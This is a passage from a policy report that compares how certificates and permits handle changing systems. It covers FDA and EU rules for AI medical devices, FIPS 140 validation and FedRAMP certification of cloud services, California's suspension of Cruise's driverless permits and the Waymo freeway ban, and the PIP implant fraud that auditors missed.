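Ending the five-year limit would save makers the cost of renewals, but certificates would no longer expire by default. If a notified body did not notice that a device had changed, its certificate could remain valid indefinitely.

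AI devices may also face two tests for the same update: whether it is a significant change under device law, and whether it is a substantial modification under the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, which may not remove this overlap.

### General-purpose models

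Freyer and colleagues, who include an employee of the device maker Philips, welcome change control plans but object that they cover only the changes a maker can foresee when it applies. The maker of a scan classifier can foresee retraining it on new scans. But if a company builds an assistant for doctors on somebody else's language model, it cannot know what the supplier will change next year, so it cannot give FDA a specific list of modifications.

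Regulators still have some time to deal with this problem. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

FDA asked for ideas in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and does not change its policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists some difficulties: these devices can accept open-ended questions, give varying answers, perform several tasks and change when somebody edits a prompt. A minimum sensitivity is useful for software that looks for one disease but hard to set for an assistant that answers any question.

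A device's performance may also drift without a distinct change to the device. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that FDA's quality rules require a new test after a design change, so such drift might not trigger one. She also criticises the discussion paper for not explaining how makers should set their pass marks.

One answer is for device makers to use contracts and technical controls to detect and respond to suppliers' updates, and FDA asks how they could do this. A contract could, for example, require the supplier to give 60 days' notice of an update or to keep the old model available until the maker had tested the new one. Suppliers could also voluntarily send FDA files about their models, which device makers could refer to in their applications. The maker would still have to evaluate the finished device.

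Another option is to retest the device regularly, whether or not anyone has reported a change. FDA compares this with the way doctors qualify, practise under supervision and undergo periodic reassessment. A maker could repeat a set of benchmark tests and have clinicians review a sample of the device's answers. This way, the maker would not have to predict the supplier's next update, but the tests would have to cover the questions doctors actually ask.

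FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it.

Regular retesting could require people to grade thousands of answers, so makers may use another language model as the judge. The judge can also change, which might raise or lower a device's score even if the device stayed the same. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes that a maker who uses an AI judge to select an update under a plan should also document an independent clinical evaluation.

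Formal FDA policy on generative AI could be years away, according to Covington. FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to medical AI in April 2019 and its final guidance on change control plans in December 2024. At the same pace, guidance on generative AI would arrive in 2032. In the meantime, FDA could decide case by case, as it did with the first change control plans.

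## Government software: FIPS 140 validation and FedRAMP authorisation

The maker of a medical device can usually choose when to retrain its model, but a software company has less choice about when to release a security patch, because attackers may start using a flaw as soon as it becomes public. Two US government schemes cover software that needs frequent patches. FIPS 140 is a standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and handle the keys. Each certificate covers a named version of a module. FedRAMP certifies cloud services for federal agencies and then monitors them as they change.

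Suppose a federal agency wants Tallis's assistant to answer questions from job applicants. Tallis hosts the assistant as a cloud service, so it applies for FedRAMP certification. The assistant encrypts applicants' addresses and work histories with a module that Tallis licenses from another company, and the agency expects that module to have a FIPS 140 certificate.

### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

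The US standards institute NIST and its Canadian counterpart run the validation programme, known as the CMVP. A maker pays an accredited laboratory to test its module. The laboratory sends a report to the CMVP, which reviews it and issues a certificate, usually for five years. The certificate names the maker, the module's version and the operating environment in which the laboratory tested it.

Federal agencies must require the certificate. NIST regards data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unprotected plain text, however good the encryption is. But the certificate covers only the module, and the laboratory does not check whether the product uses it correctly. If Tallis licensed a validated module but forgot to encrypt one of its databases, the certificate would still be accurate.

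### The active, historical and revoked lists

The database described in NIST's *Validated Modules* gives each certificate one of three statuses.

| Status | Typical reason | What a federal agency may do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The module passed and its certificate is still current | Use the module in new and existing systems |
| Historical | The certificate is over five years old, NIST no longer approves one of its algorithms, or the module depends on another historical module | Keep it or buy it for an existing system after weighing the risk, but not put it in a new one |
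| Revoked | The module has a security flaw, the maker gave false information, or the documentation has errors that affect security | Not rely on the certificate to show compliance |

Historical status is milder than an ISO suspension. Agencies can keep using the module, and NIST has no deadline for restoring or revoking the certificate.

The largest recent loss of status happened because a new edition of the standard replaced the old one, not because of faults. FedRAMP (2026) told cloud providers in July that all certificates under the old edition, FIPS 140-2, would become historical on 21 September 2026. To return to the active list, a maker needed a certificate under the new edition, FIPS 140-3, and many were still waiting for one.

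The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems. Under its *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026), it considers systems with historical modules case by case and refuses any with revoked ones.

Revocation usually starts with a report of a flaw, perhaps from a public vulnerability database. If the report looks specific enough, the CMVP removes identifying details and passes it to the laboratory that tested the module. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), the laboratory then investigates with NIST and the Canadian authority. The two authorities can revoke the certificate, add a warning to it or do nothing.

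The laboratory therefore helps investigate its own work, and it has a reason to play down the flaw. The CMVP can give a laboratory five penalty points for a security failure in a module it tested. If a laboratory collects 12 points in two years, the CMVP recommends that the accreditation body suspend it, so three such failures in that period could be enough.

A maker that finds a flaw itself must report it and propose a date for fixing it. The CMVP takes this into account and may leave the certificate active until it has reviewed the repaired version. This gives makers some reason to report flaws, although agencies may meanwhile be using a module that the CMVP knows is faulty.

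### What a security patch does to the certificate

Suppose researchers publish a serious flaw in Tallis's module on 1 March, and the maker releases a patch on 3 March. The old version is still validated, but the patched version is not, because no laboratory has tested the new code. Tallis must either keep using the validated module, which attackers know how to break, or install the patched one, which counts as no encryption for federal purposes.

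NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated 4 December 2026) strongly advises organisations to patch first and makers to seek a fast revalidation afterwards. It adds that the CMVP has neither the information nor the authority to make that decision for them. An agency that follows the advice could still have to explain to an auditor why it is using an unvalidated module.

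The manual lists 12 types of submission. Four of them cover most changes to the code.

| Change | What the laboratory does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on security | Confirms this and tests the requirements the change touches | Same certificate, same end date |
| Repair of a published vulnerability | Tests the affected requirements and runs a reduced set of regression tests, which check that the module still works as before | Same certificate, same end date, old version usually removed |
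| Other security changes of less than 30% | Tests the affected requirements, runs the full regression tests and applies the latest guidance | New certificate, new end date |
| Anything larger | Tests the whole module again | New certificate, new end date |

The 30% limit applies separately to several features, such as the approved algorithms, security services and self-tests. A maker could change two of ten security services and two of ten self-tests and stay within the limit, because each change counts as 20%.

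For a vulnerability repair, the laboratory must confirm that the maker changed only what the repair required. The maker can then ignore most guidance that NIST has published since the original validation. A maker that adds even a small new feature to the patch cannot use this route, so it has a reason to keep urgent repairs separate from other work.

When the CMVP approves the repair, it normally removes the old version from the certificate, which in effect revokes that version's validation. If approval came on 1 July, Tallis's old module would remain validated through 30 June, although attackers had known about the flaw for four months. An agency that looked only at the certificate would have had no reason to patch until July. The CMVP can leave the old version on the certificate if the maker shows that users can avoid the flaw by following the module's security policy.

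### How long validation takes

Waiting times were longest around 2024. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports a government wait of 728 days for FIPS 140-3 validations in May 2024, up from 647 days the previous October. Corsec, which helps companies through validation, took the figures from an automated monitoring project. To shorten the queue, the CMVP began offering interim certificates, which last two years and require less government checking of the laboratory's work.

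The wait seems to have shortened since. The cryptographic module for the Go programming language entered the queue on 20 May 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, and spent its first 200 days waiting for a review to start. NIST (2026) validated it on 27 April 2026, 342 days after it entered the queue. By the time its maintainers announced the certificate in Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), they had released the next version of the module and put it in the queue.

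Another maker, SafeLogic, submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). On 30 November, 195 days later, the module was still at the stage where the CMVP and the laboratory settle comments on the report.

In July 2026, FedRAMP counted 285 modules in review and another 234 in laboratory testing. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181 entries on 30 November. If that list covers the same stages as FedRAMP's count of modules in review, the number in review fell by more than a third in about four months.

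None of these figures show how long it takes to validate a security patch. NIST's list includes only full submissions and the larger updates, so vulnerability repairs do not appear on it. NIST calls the process for these repairs "expedited". They may well take much less time than a new module, but it is unclear how much less. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a NIST project to automate parts of the validation process.

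### When FedRAMP accepts an unvalidated patch

FedRAMP has settled the conflict between patching and validation for cloud services, mostly in favour of patching. Its January 2025 policy on cryptographic modules distinguished between a module with only the patches that the CMVP has validated and an "update stream", which includes the latest patches whether or not they are validated. FedRAMP generally preferred the update stream when a provider could not use a module that was both validated and free of known flaws.

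In response, Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes widely used cryptographic software, announced in August 2025 that it would issue patches for its validated modules as soon as they were ready. It told users they could install the patches without breaking compliance, as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same.

FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) keeps the policy in the current rules. Services in Class D, the highest certification class, must use either modules with active validations or update streams of those modules. The rules recommend or merely permit this for lower classes. Each provider must also list its modules and state whether each is validated or an update stream, so an agency can see where Tallis relies on an unvalidated patch.

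In October 2026 FedRAMP added a note that excludes new algorithms. Tallis can immediately install a patch that corrects a fault in an encryption algorithm the laboratory tested, but if the patch also adds a new algorithm, Tallis cannot count that algorithm as validated, because no laboratory has examined it.

The rule also applies only if the original module's validation is active, so a patched version of a module that became historical in September would not qualify. FedRAMP advised providers in that position either to move early to a successor that was still in the queue or to stay on the historical module, and to record either choice as a risk. It published further proposed changes to the rule for comment in October.

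Agencies may not need a validated module for everything in the service. FedRAMP used to assume that all federal customer data was sensitive. It now expects FIPS 140 encryption only for sensitive data, and providers must document where they use it, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. Applicants' addresses would presumably still count as sensitive, but the agency's published list of vacancies would not.

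### Monitoring under the 2026 rules

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 took effect on 4 July, though FedRAMP will not enforce most of them for existing services until January 2027. The rules also changed the name of FedRAMP's approval to "certification", because too many people thought a "FedRAMP authorization" meant the whole government had accepted the risk of using a service. Each agency still makes that decision for itself.

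FedRAMP has two paths to certification. The older one, Rev5, closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028. The newer one, 20x, left its pilot phase in June 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Tallis would be wise to choose 20x, since a Rev5 certification could need replacing within two years.

After certification, a provider must send in a report every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) lists what each report must contain, including:

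- changes to the certification data, made or planned
- vulnerabilities the provider has decided to accept
- the most far-reaching changes to the service
- security incidents, or a statement that there were none
- the agencies that use the service directly.

This gives FedRAMP four reports a year, compared with one surveillance audit a year under UL's terms. But the provider writes the reports, so if Tallis failed to notice an incident, it could sincerely believe it had none to report. FedRAMP must periodically review how providers handle incidents and can treat a lack of reports as a reason to look more closely.

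The May 2026 draft of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires an agency to email FedRAMP if a provider's report worries the agency enough that it may stop using the service.

### Significant changes

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the older Rev5 procedure, under which Tallis would have met an agency official before making a significant change. Unless they agreed that the change was routine, Tallis would then have written a formal request and started engaging an assessor. FedRAMP has been moving Rev5 providers to a system of notices, and said in *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) that it hoped most would adopt the new system by the end of 2026.

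Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), providers sort each significant change into one of four categories. Routine recurring changes follow the lightest rules, and the 20x pilot exempted them from formal notices. "Adaptive" changes are those that fit none of the other categories, and the pilot required a notice within ten business days after the provider finished them. "Transformative" changes are the largest a provider can make without a new assessment, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine they are now the only ones that require 30 days' notice. A move to another certification class requires a new assessment.

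A provider may therefore make an adaptive change first and tell its customers afterwards. This is faster than asking for permission, but it relies on the provider to categorise the change correctly. A provider that called a transformative change adaptive would save a month, though an assessor could discover the mislabelling later from the auditable records that FedRAMP requires.

Under the pilot rules in *Significant Change Notifications* (2026), FedRAMP may require a provider under a corrective action plan to delay significant changes or get approval for them in advance. A corrective action plan is the provider's written commitment to fix a failure by a certain date.

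### From a missed rule to revocation

The steps after a failure depend on which rule the provider broke. If the provider has not set up proper incident reporting, FedRAMP (2026) asks for a corrective action plan and allows three months before considering revoking the certification.

FedRAMP originally planned to make its rules on vulnerabilities compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities faster, and FedRAMP (2026) brought its date forward to 7 December 2026. A provider that is not ready may keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and all agencies will be told about it. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

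In March 2026, FedRAMP proposed five steps for repeated failures. At the third failure, it would inform all agencies, mark the service as in remediation and publish a summary of what went wrong. At the fourth, it would warn agencies that revocation was pending. At the fifth, it would end the certification. It is unclear whether the final rules kept these steps.

Since July 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has been able to show a service as "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)", with a log of its certification history. This status is weaker than an ISO suspension because the certification stays valid. It is also more informative for customers, who can see that something is wrong before the provider loses its certification.

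### Services that did not answer their email

In July 2026 FedRAMP put several providers on notice of revocation because they had not replied to a message. Every provider must keep a security inbox that FedRAMP can use in an emergency, and FedRAMP announced a test of these inboxes on 7 July. When some providers did not respond, it searched its records for other contacts and asked the agencies using their services for help, but some still did not answer.

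FedRAMP published the results on 22 July. It gave the remaining providers until 3 p.m. on 4 August to send a corrective action plan, which had to be complete by 31 August (FedRAMP, 2026). Providers that missed the 4 August deadline would lose their certification the next day.

It is unclear whether FedRAMP revoked any certifications on 5 August, or restored any afterwards. FedRAMP's (2026) changelog runs to mid-November and mentions no revocations, but it mainly records new rules and website changes. The certification history on each service's marketplace page would be a better source.

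An unanswered email is a serious reason to revoke a certification. If FedRAMP could not reach Tallis during an attack, it could not tell Tallis to disconnect the assistant or find out whose data was at risk. There were only 29 days between the announcement of the test and the threatened revocation, whereas withdrawing Tallis's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate over its skipped bias tests could take 17 months. FedRAMP could move this quickly partly because it ran the test itself and did not have to wait for a provider to report a failure or for an auditor to arrive.

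A revocation would probably not shut a service down. Each agency decides for itself whether to use a cloud service, so each would have to decide whether to stop, and an agency that relied on the service every day might need months to replace it.

### Applying the two designs to a hosted AI model

If Tallis's assistant needed a FIPS-style certificate for each version, and approval took as long as it did for the Go module, Tallis would replace the underlying model three times before the first certificate was issued. Tallis may not be able to keep the old model while it waits, because the supplier can retire it.

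The shortcut for repairs would not help much. A laboratory can compare two versions of an encryption module and confirm that the maker changed only the faulty part. But if Tallis's supplier retrains a language model to stop it giving out wrong interview times, the retraining could also change its answers about salaries or disability. A laboratory would have to test everything else the model does to confirm that nothing else had changed. The 30% limit would also be hard to apply, because retraining may change nearly every number inside the model without changing the list of things it can do. The change could then count as almost 100% or as zero.

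FedRAMP suits a hosted model better because it is designed for services that change and focuses on how the provider manages the changes. Tallis's Monday prompt edits might count as routine changes, and its quarterly model replacements as adaptive or transformative ones, but FedRAMP would have to give clearer guidance before providers classified them consistently.

FedRAMP certification concerns security. A new model that told applicants the wrong closing date could satisfy every FedRAMP rule as long as it kept their data safe. To cover this kind of failure, FedRAMP's quarterly reports would need to include the results of behaviour tests like those in AIUC-1. FedRAMP's vulnerability rules require providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary. An AI certification scheme could have a similar rule that a new model invalidates all earlier test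 results unless the provider shows which ones still hold.

The two designs can also work together, as they do when a FedRAMP service uses a validated module. Tallis could get a version-specific certificate for the small piece of code, changed perhaps once a year, that decides whether the assistant may cancel an interview. The language model would come under continuous monitoring. Even if a new model behaved badly, it could not cancel an interview unless the certified code allowed it.

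AI services currently appear to go through the same certification as other cloud services, though FedRAMP gives some of them priority. It published criteria for priority in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to the priority list on 2 September. Being on the list does not mean a service is certified, and the changelog does not record when ChatGPT obtained certification. The 20x path is still new. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under it, one class below the highest, on 2 November 2026.

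Also in November, FedRAMP began showing on each marketplace page which outside services a product depends on, how it uses them and whether they are FedRAMP certified. An agency could therefore check whether the company that supplies Tallis's language model has its own certification. The agency would probably still have to ask Tallis which version of the model the assistant was using in any given week.

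## Cruise in California: an AI system loses its permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has more direct power over driverless cars than FedRAMP has over cloud services, because it can order a company to take its cars off the road the same day. In October 2023 it gave that order to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned.

Cruise had DMV permits to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to run a commercial driverless service, which the DMV calls deployment. It also needed a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers.

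### From the collision to the suspension

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

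Cruise's staff met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. In January 2024, Cruise published a different account of the video by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate. The firm found that in the day's briefings Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. Those at the meetings did not describe it because they planned to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions.

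Three agencies were investigating the crash, and each got a full account of it at a different time. The third was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video, but leaves the dragging out of its written report. It tells the CPUC by phone that the car stopped immediately |
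| 5 October | The CPUC asks for the video |
| 11 October | Cruise's second report to NHTSA also omits the dragging. The CPUC hears from the DMV that a longer video exists |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
| 19 October | The CPUC receives the full video |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's two driverless permits |
| 3 November | Cruise describes the dragging in a report to NHTSA for the first time |

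The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. It suspended the permits 22 days after the collision and 11 days after it received the full video.

The suspension took effect immediately, and police could impound any car that Cruise kept running under a suspended permit. Cruise had five days to request a hearing about its deployment permit, and the DMV would have had to hold it within 21 days. The request would not have paused the suspension. The ISO rules and the EU AI Act leave open whether such a request pauses the suspension of a certificate.

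The DMV suspended Cruise's licence, although some news reports, including one in Newsday, said it had revoked it. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver. The order applied only in California, but Cruise grounded its driverless cars across the country within three days, as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. Cruise later paused its supervised and manual driving too.

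### Unreasonable risk and misrepresentation

The DMV gave two reasons for suspending the deployment permit. One was that the cars were not safe for public operation. The pullover had increased the risk of further injury and suggested that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved.

The DMV drew this conclusion about the whole fleet from one crash. The car had been operating under the deployment permit, so the DMV had to explain why it was also stopping the driverless test cars. In its second *Order of Suspension* (2023), it said the car's behaviour raised concerns that the test cars had the same weakness, and that they posed an unreasonable risk until the DMV could determine whether they were safe. Cruise therefore had to stop driverless testing while the DMV assessed the cars' safety, whereas under the ISO rules for management systems, a certificate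 normally stays valid while the certifier investigates.

The DMV could also act on how the cars performed, without having to find out whether a software update had caused the fault or whether the software still matched what Cruise had described when it applied. When a system changes often, acting on performance avoids long arguments about which version a certificate covers.

The other ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise's silence about the pullover hindered the department's ability to evaluate the cars effectively and in time. Quinn Emanuel agreed that nobody had described the dragging aloud, so this ground does not depend on whose account of the video is right.

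It is hard to tell whether the DMV would have suspended the permits if Cruise had been open from the start. The safety ground alone was legally enough to suspend them. But the DMV had the full video for 11 days before it stopped the cars, which is a long time if it thought they were an immediate danger. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound" by senior staff.

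Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, GM, and that its report contained almost nothing about dealings between the two. Ten months after the firm's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The charge concerned Cruise's written report to NHTSA, so it does not establish what Cruise intended at the DMV meeting, but it makes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion look too favorable to Cruise.

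### Why a recall was not enough

To regain its permits, Cruise had to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension". The orders set no tests or pass marks. The DMV said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it had told Cruise what steps to take before applying, that the department would have to be satisfied with the result, and that there was "no set time for a suspension".

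Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the pullover to two errors. The car had classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. It had also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise changed the software and recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023.

The recall could resolve the safety ground if the new software worked, but it could not address what Cruise had told officials. Cruise dealt with that by changing its management. Its chief executive left, nine other people followed in December, and the company created the post of chief safety officer.

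Cruise does not seem to have regained either driverless permit. In December 2024 it was running cars with safety drivers in Dallas and Houston and was still only planning tests in California, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. It is unclear whether the DMV turned down an application or Cruise never submitted one.

### The utilities commission and the federal government

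Cruise's authority to carry passengers without a driver lapsed automatically when the DMV suspended its permit, but it would not necessarily return if the DMV restored that permit. The CPUC reserved the right, in a footnote to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), to suspend or revoke the permit it had issued even if the DMV reinstated Cruise's DMV permit.

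The 1 December ruling ordered Cruise to explain why the CPUC should not punish it for withholding information for 15 days. It also objected to a blog post in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Under the CPUC's rules, a company can break the duty not to mislead without intending to, so Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent was not a complete defence.

Cruise proposed a settlement, and the CPUC accepted a modified version on 20 June 2024, according to the *CPED Monthly Activity Report* (2024). Cruise paid $7,500 for each of the 15 days, or $112,500, which Carrier Management (2024) reported as the maximum penalty. State law lets the CPUC impose such a fine instead of suspending or revoking a permit.

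NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on 26 September 2024, added $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports. It also required Cruise to report every 90 days on:

- each material software update expected to affect how the cars drove
- known traffic violations by cars driving themselves
- the safety measures Cruise used, and the results that would make it reduce its operations.

These duties were to last two years, with a possible third. They would have given NHTSA a regular record of changes to the software, which few AI certification schemes provide. But NHTSA imposed the duties almost a year after the crash, and GM closed the robotaxi business before the first report on software updates was due.

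The criminal case ended in November 2024 with a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement, described in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The agreement required a safety compliance programme and annual reports, and prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke its terms.

### The end of the robotaxi business

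GM (2024) announced on 10 December that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The three penalties totalled about $2.1 million, far less than the expected annual savings.

GM did not mention the suspension, but the suspension probably hastened Cruise's end. Cruise lost its fares and more than 13 months of driverless operation in California. In that time its founder resigned, it laid off a quarter of its staff, and its competitor Waymo expanded. The market had become more competitive partly because Cruise was absent.

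Still, the DMV did not close the business. Cruise itself chose to stop operating in other states, and GM kept funding it for more than a year, including $850 million announced in June 2024. That money would have lasted only into the first quarter of 2025. GM talked to outside investors and decided that the future cost was more than it wanted to pay. A robotaxi company with all its permits would have had much the same expansion costs, though with income from fares and perhaps more willing investors.

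The effects of the suspension are also hard to separate from those of the crash and the concealment. If the DMV had done nothing, Cruise might still have grounded its fleet and lost its managers once the full video became public.

### What the DMV had that a certifier lacks

Suspending Cruise's permit made it unlawful for the company to run its service, which suspending a voluntary certificate does not do. The DMV could also act on a single incident, without waiting for a scheduled audit. It suspended the permit 22 days after the collision, compared with the 11 months between the release of Tallis's untested model and the suspension of its certificate.

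Market surveillance authorities under the EU AI Act have similar powers but may find it harder to use them as quickly, partly because some failures leave less evidence. A car that drags a pedestrian through a city centre leaves an injured person, a police report and a video, while a wrongly rejected job applicant rarely has evidence like that.

Even though the crash was visible, the DMV relied on Cruise's account for about the first ten days. It learned the missing part of that account only because another agency knew about it. The DMV's incident reporting system did not catch the fault until somebody was badly hurt, although an audit might well have missed it too.

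### Sanctions short of suspension

The DMV had already tried a milder measure. After a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet on the road, according to InsideEVs. This reduced the number of cars that could have an accident but did not change how they drove.

California has since revised its rules. The state's DMV first asked for comments in April 2025 and revised the proposed text twice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The final version was approved on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

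Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notices let the DMV learn about minor failures from somebody other than the company. Public officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message" that requires cars to leave an area, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

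California's measures against driverless fleets now range widely in severity.

| Measure | Example | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | An officer sees a car run a red light | Everything, but it must respond within 72 hours |
| Emergency geofencing message | Officials clear the streets around a fire | Drive everywhere else |
| Smaller fleet | Cruise, after the fire truck collision | Run half its cars |
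| Restriction to certain roads | Waymo, November 2026 | Carry passengers on other roads |
| Suspension of driverless permits | Cruise, October 2023 | Test with a safety driver |

### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV restricted the roads that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, could use. Waymo had begun offering public freeway rides in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides that month. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo filed a federal recall in June describing more than a dozen such incidents, and that it resumed the rides later in the year.

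On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar the company from freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction became public only on 17 November.

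The DMV acted five days after the second incident, compared with 22 days for Cruise. It had the advantage of earlier incidents, which its spokesman told KQED for *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) had already led to restrictions and corrective action. The November failure therefore suggested that the corrections had not worked. This also supports the DMV's refusal to treat a recall as sufficient in Cruise's case, since a recall shows that a company has changed its software but not that the change has solved the problem.

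Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept carrying them on ordinary streets and kept testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that before Waymo can resume freeway service in California, it must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

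### Whether stopping a fleet is disproportionate

Driverless car companies argue that regulators should judge them on their whole record. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents" and noted that nobody was hurt on Route 101. In earlier disputes it has cited its own figures, in which its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If those figures are right, taking Waymo's cars off the road could lead to 100 such crashes for every 18 now, assuming average human drivers made all the same trips.

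The DMV replied to Waymo that the same failure kept recurring where people were working on the road, despite the earlier corrections. That can happen even when the average record is good. Waymo's figures cover its driverless passenger miles in general, and it had offered freeway rides for only about a year, so the figures provide little evidence of how its cars behave at a closed freeway lane.

Shared software is also a reason to treat a fleet differently from a group of human drivers. When one person drives into a construction zone, the police learn little about other drivers, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the mistake, as three did on Route 101. The DMV relied on similar reasoning when it extended Cruise's suspension to the test cars.

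The freeway ban answers much of the objection because it stops only the kind of driving in which the fault appeared. A similar restriction would have been harder to design for Cruise, because its cars could hit a pedestrian on any street. The DMV might have let the cars operate on condition that they stayed still after every collision until a person had checked underneath, but it would have had to rely on Cruise to report whether they complied.

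## When the certifier misses the failure: PIP implants and Delve

A certifier can suspend a certificate only if it learns of a failure. California's DMV relied on Cruise's account of the crash for about ten days before it learned what was missing. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, audited the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) for 12 years and never discovered that PIP was filling most of its silicone implants with an unapproved gel. PIP deliberately hid the gel from TÜV Rheinland.

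### Twelve years of audits at PIP

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland in October 1997 as its notified body under the EU's Medical Devices Directive, since replaced by the Medical Device Regulation. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design file, which named a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil.

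The directive required notified bodies to inspect periodically and check that the maker was following its approved quality system. They could arrive unannounced and test products, but they did not have to. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In those years it did not examine PIP's business records or order tests on the implants.

PIP bought some NuSil gel and made its own cheaper gel from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from the auditors, who announced their visits about ten days ahead. An auditor who read the purchasing procedure and asked for a NuSil delivery note would have found both in order.

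Adding up the delivery notes would have been a better check. For example, a factory that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its delivery notes show only 8 tonnes of the approved gel, the factory is also filling implants with something else.

The French medicines regulator, then called AFSSAPS, discovered the fraud after reports of ruptured implants increased. Its inspectors visited the factory in March 2010 and found that most of the silicone implants PIP had made since 2001 contained an unapproved gel. At the end of the month, the regulator banned the sale and use of the implants. PIP lost its certificate only after this discovery, so it had remained certified during about nine years of fraud.

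Losing the certificate made little difference by then, because PIP was already going into liquidation. It also did nothing for the several hundred thousand women who had the implants. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

### The Schmitt ruling and the French courts

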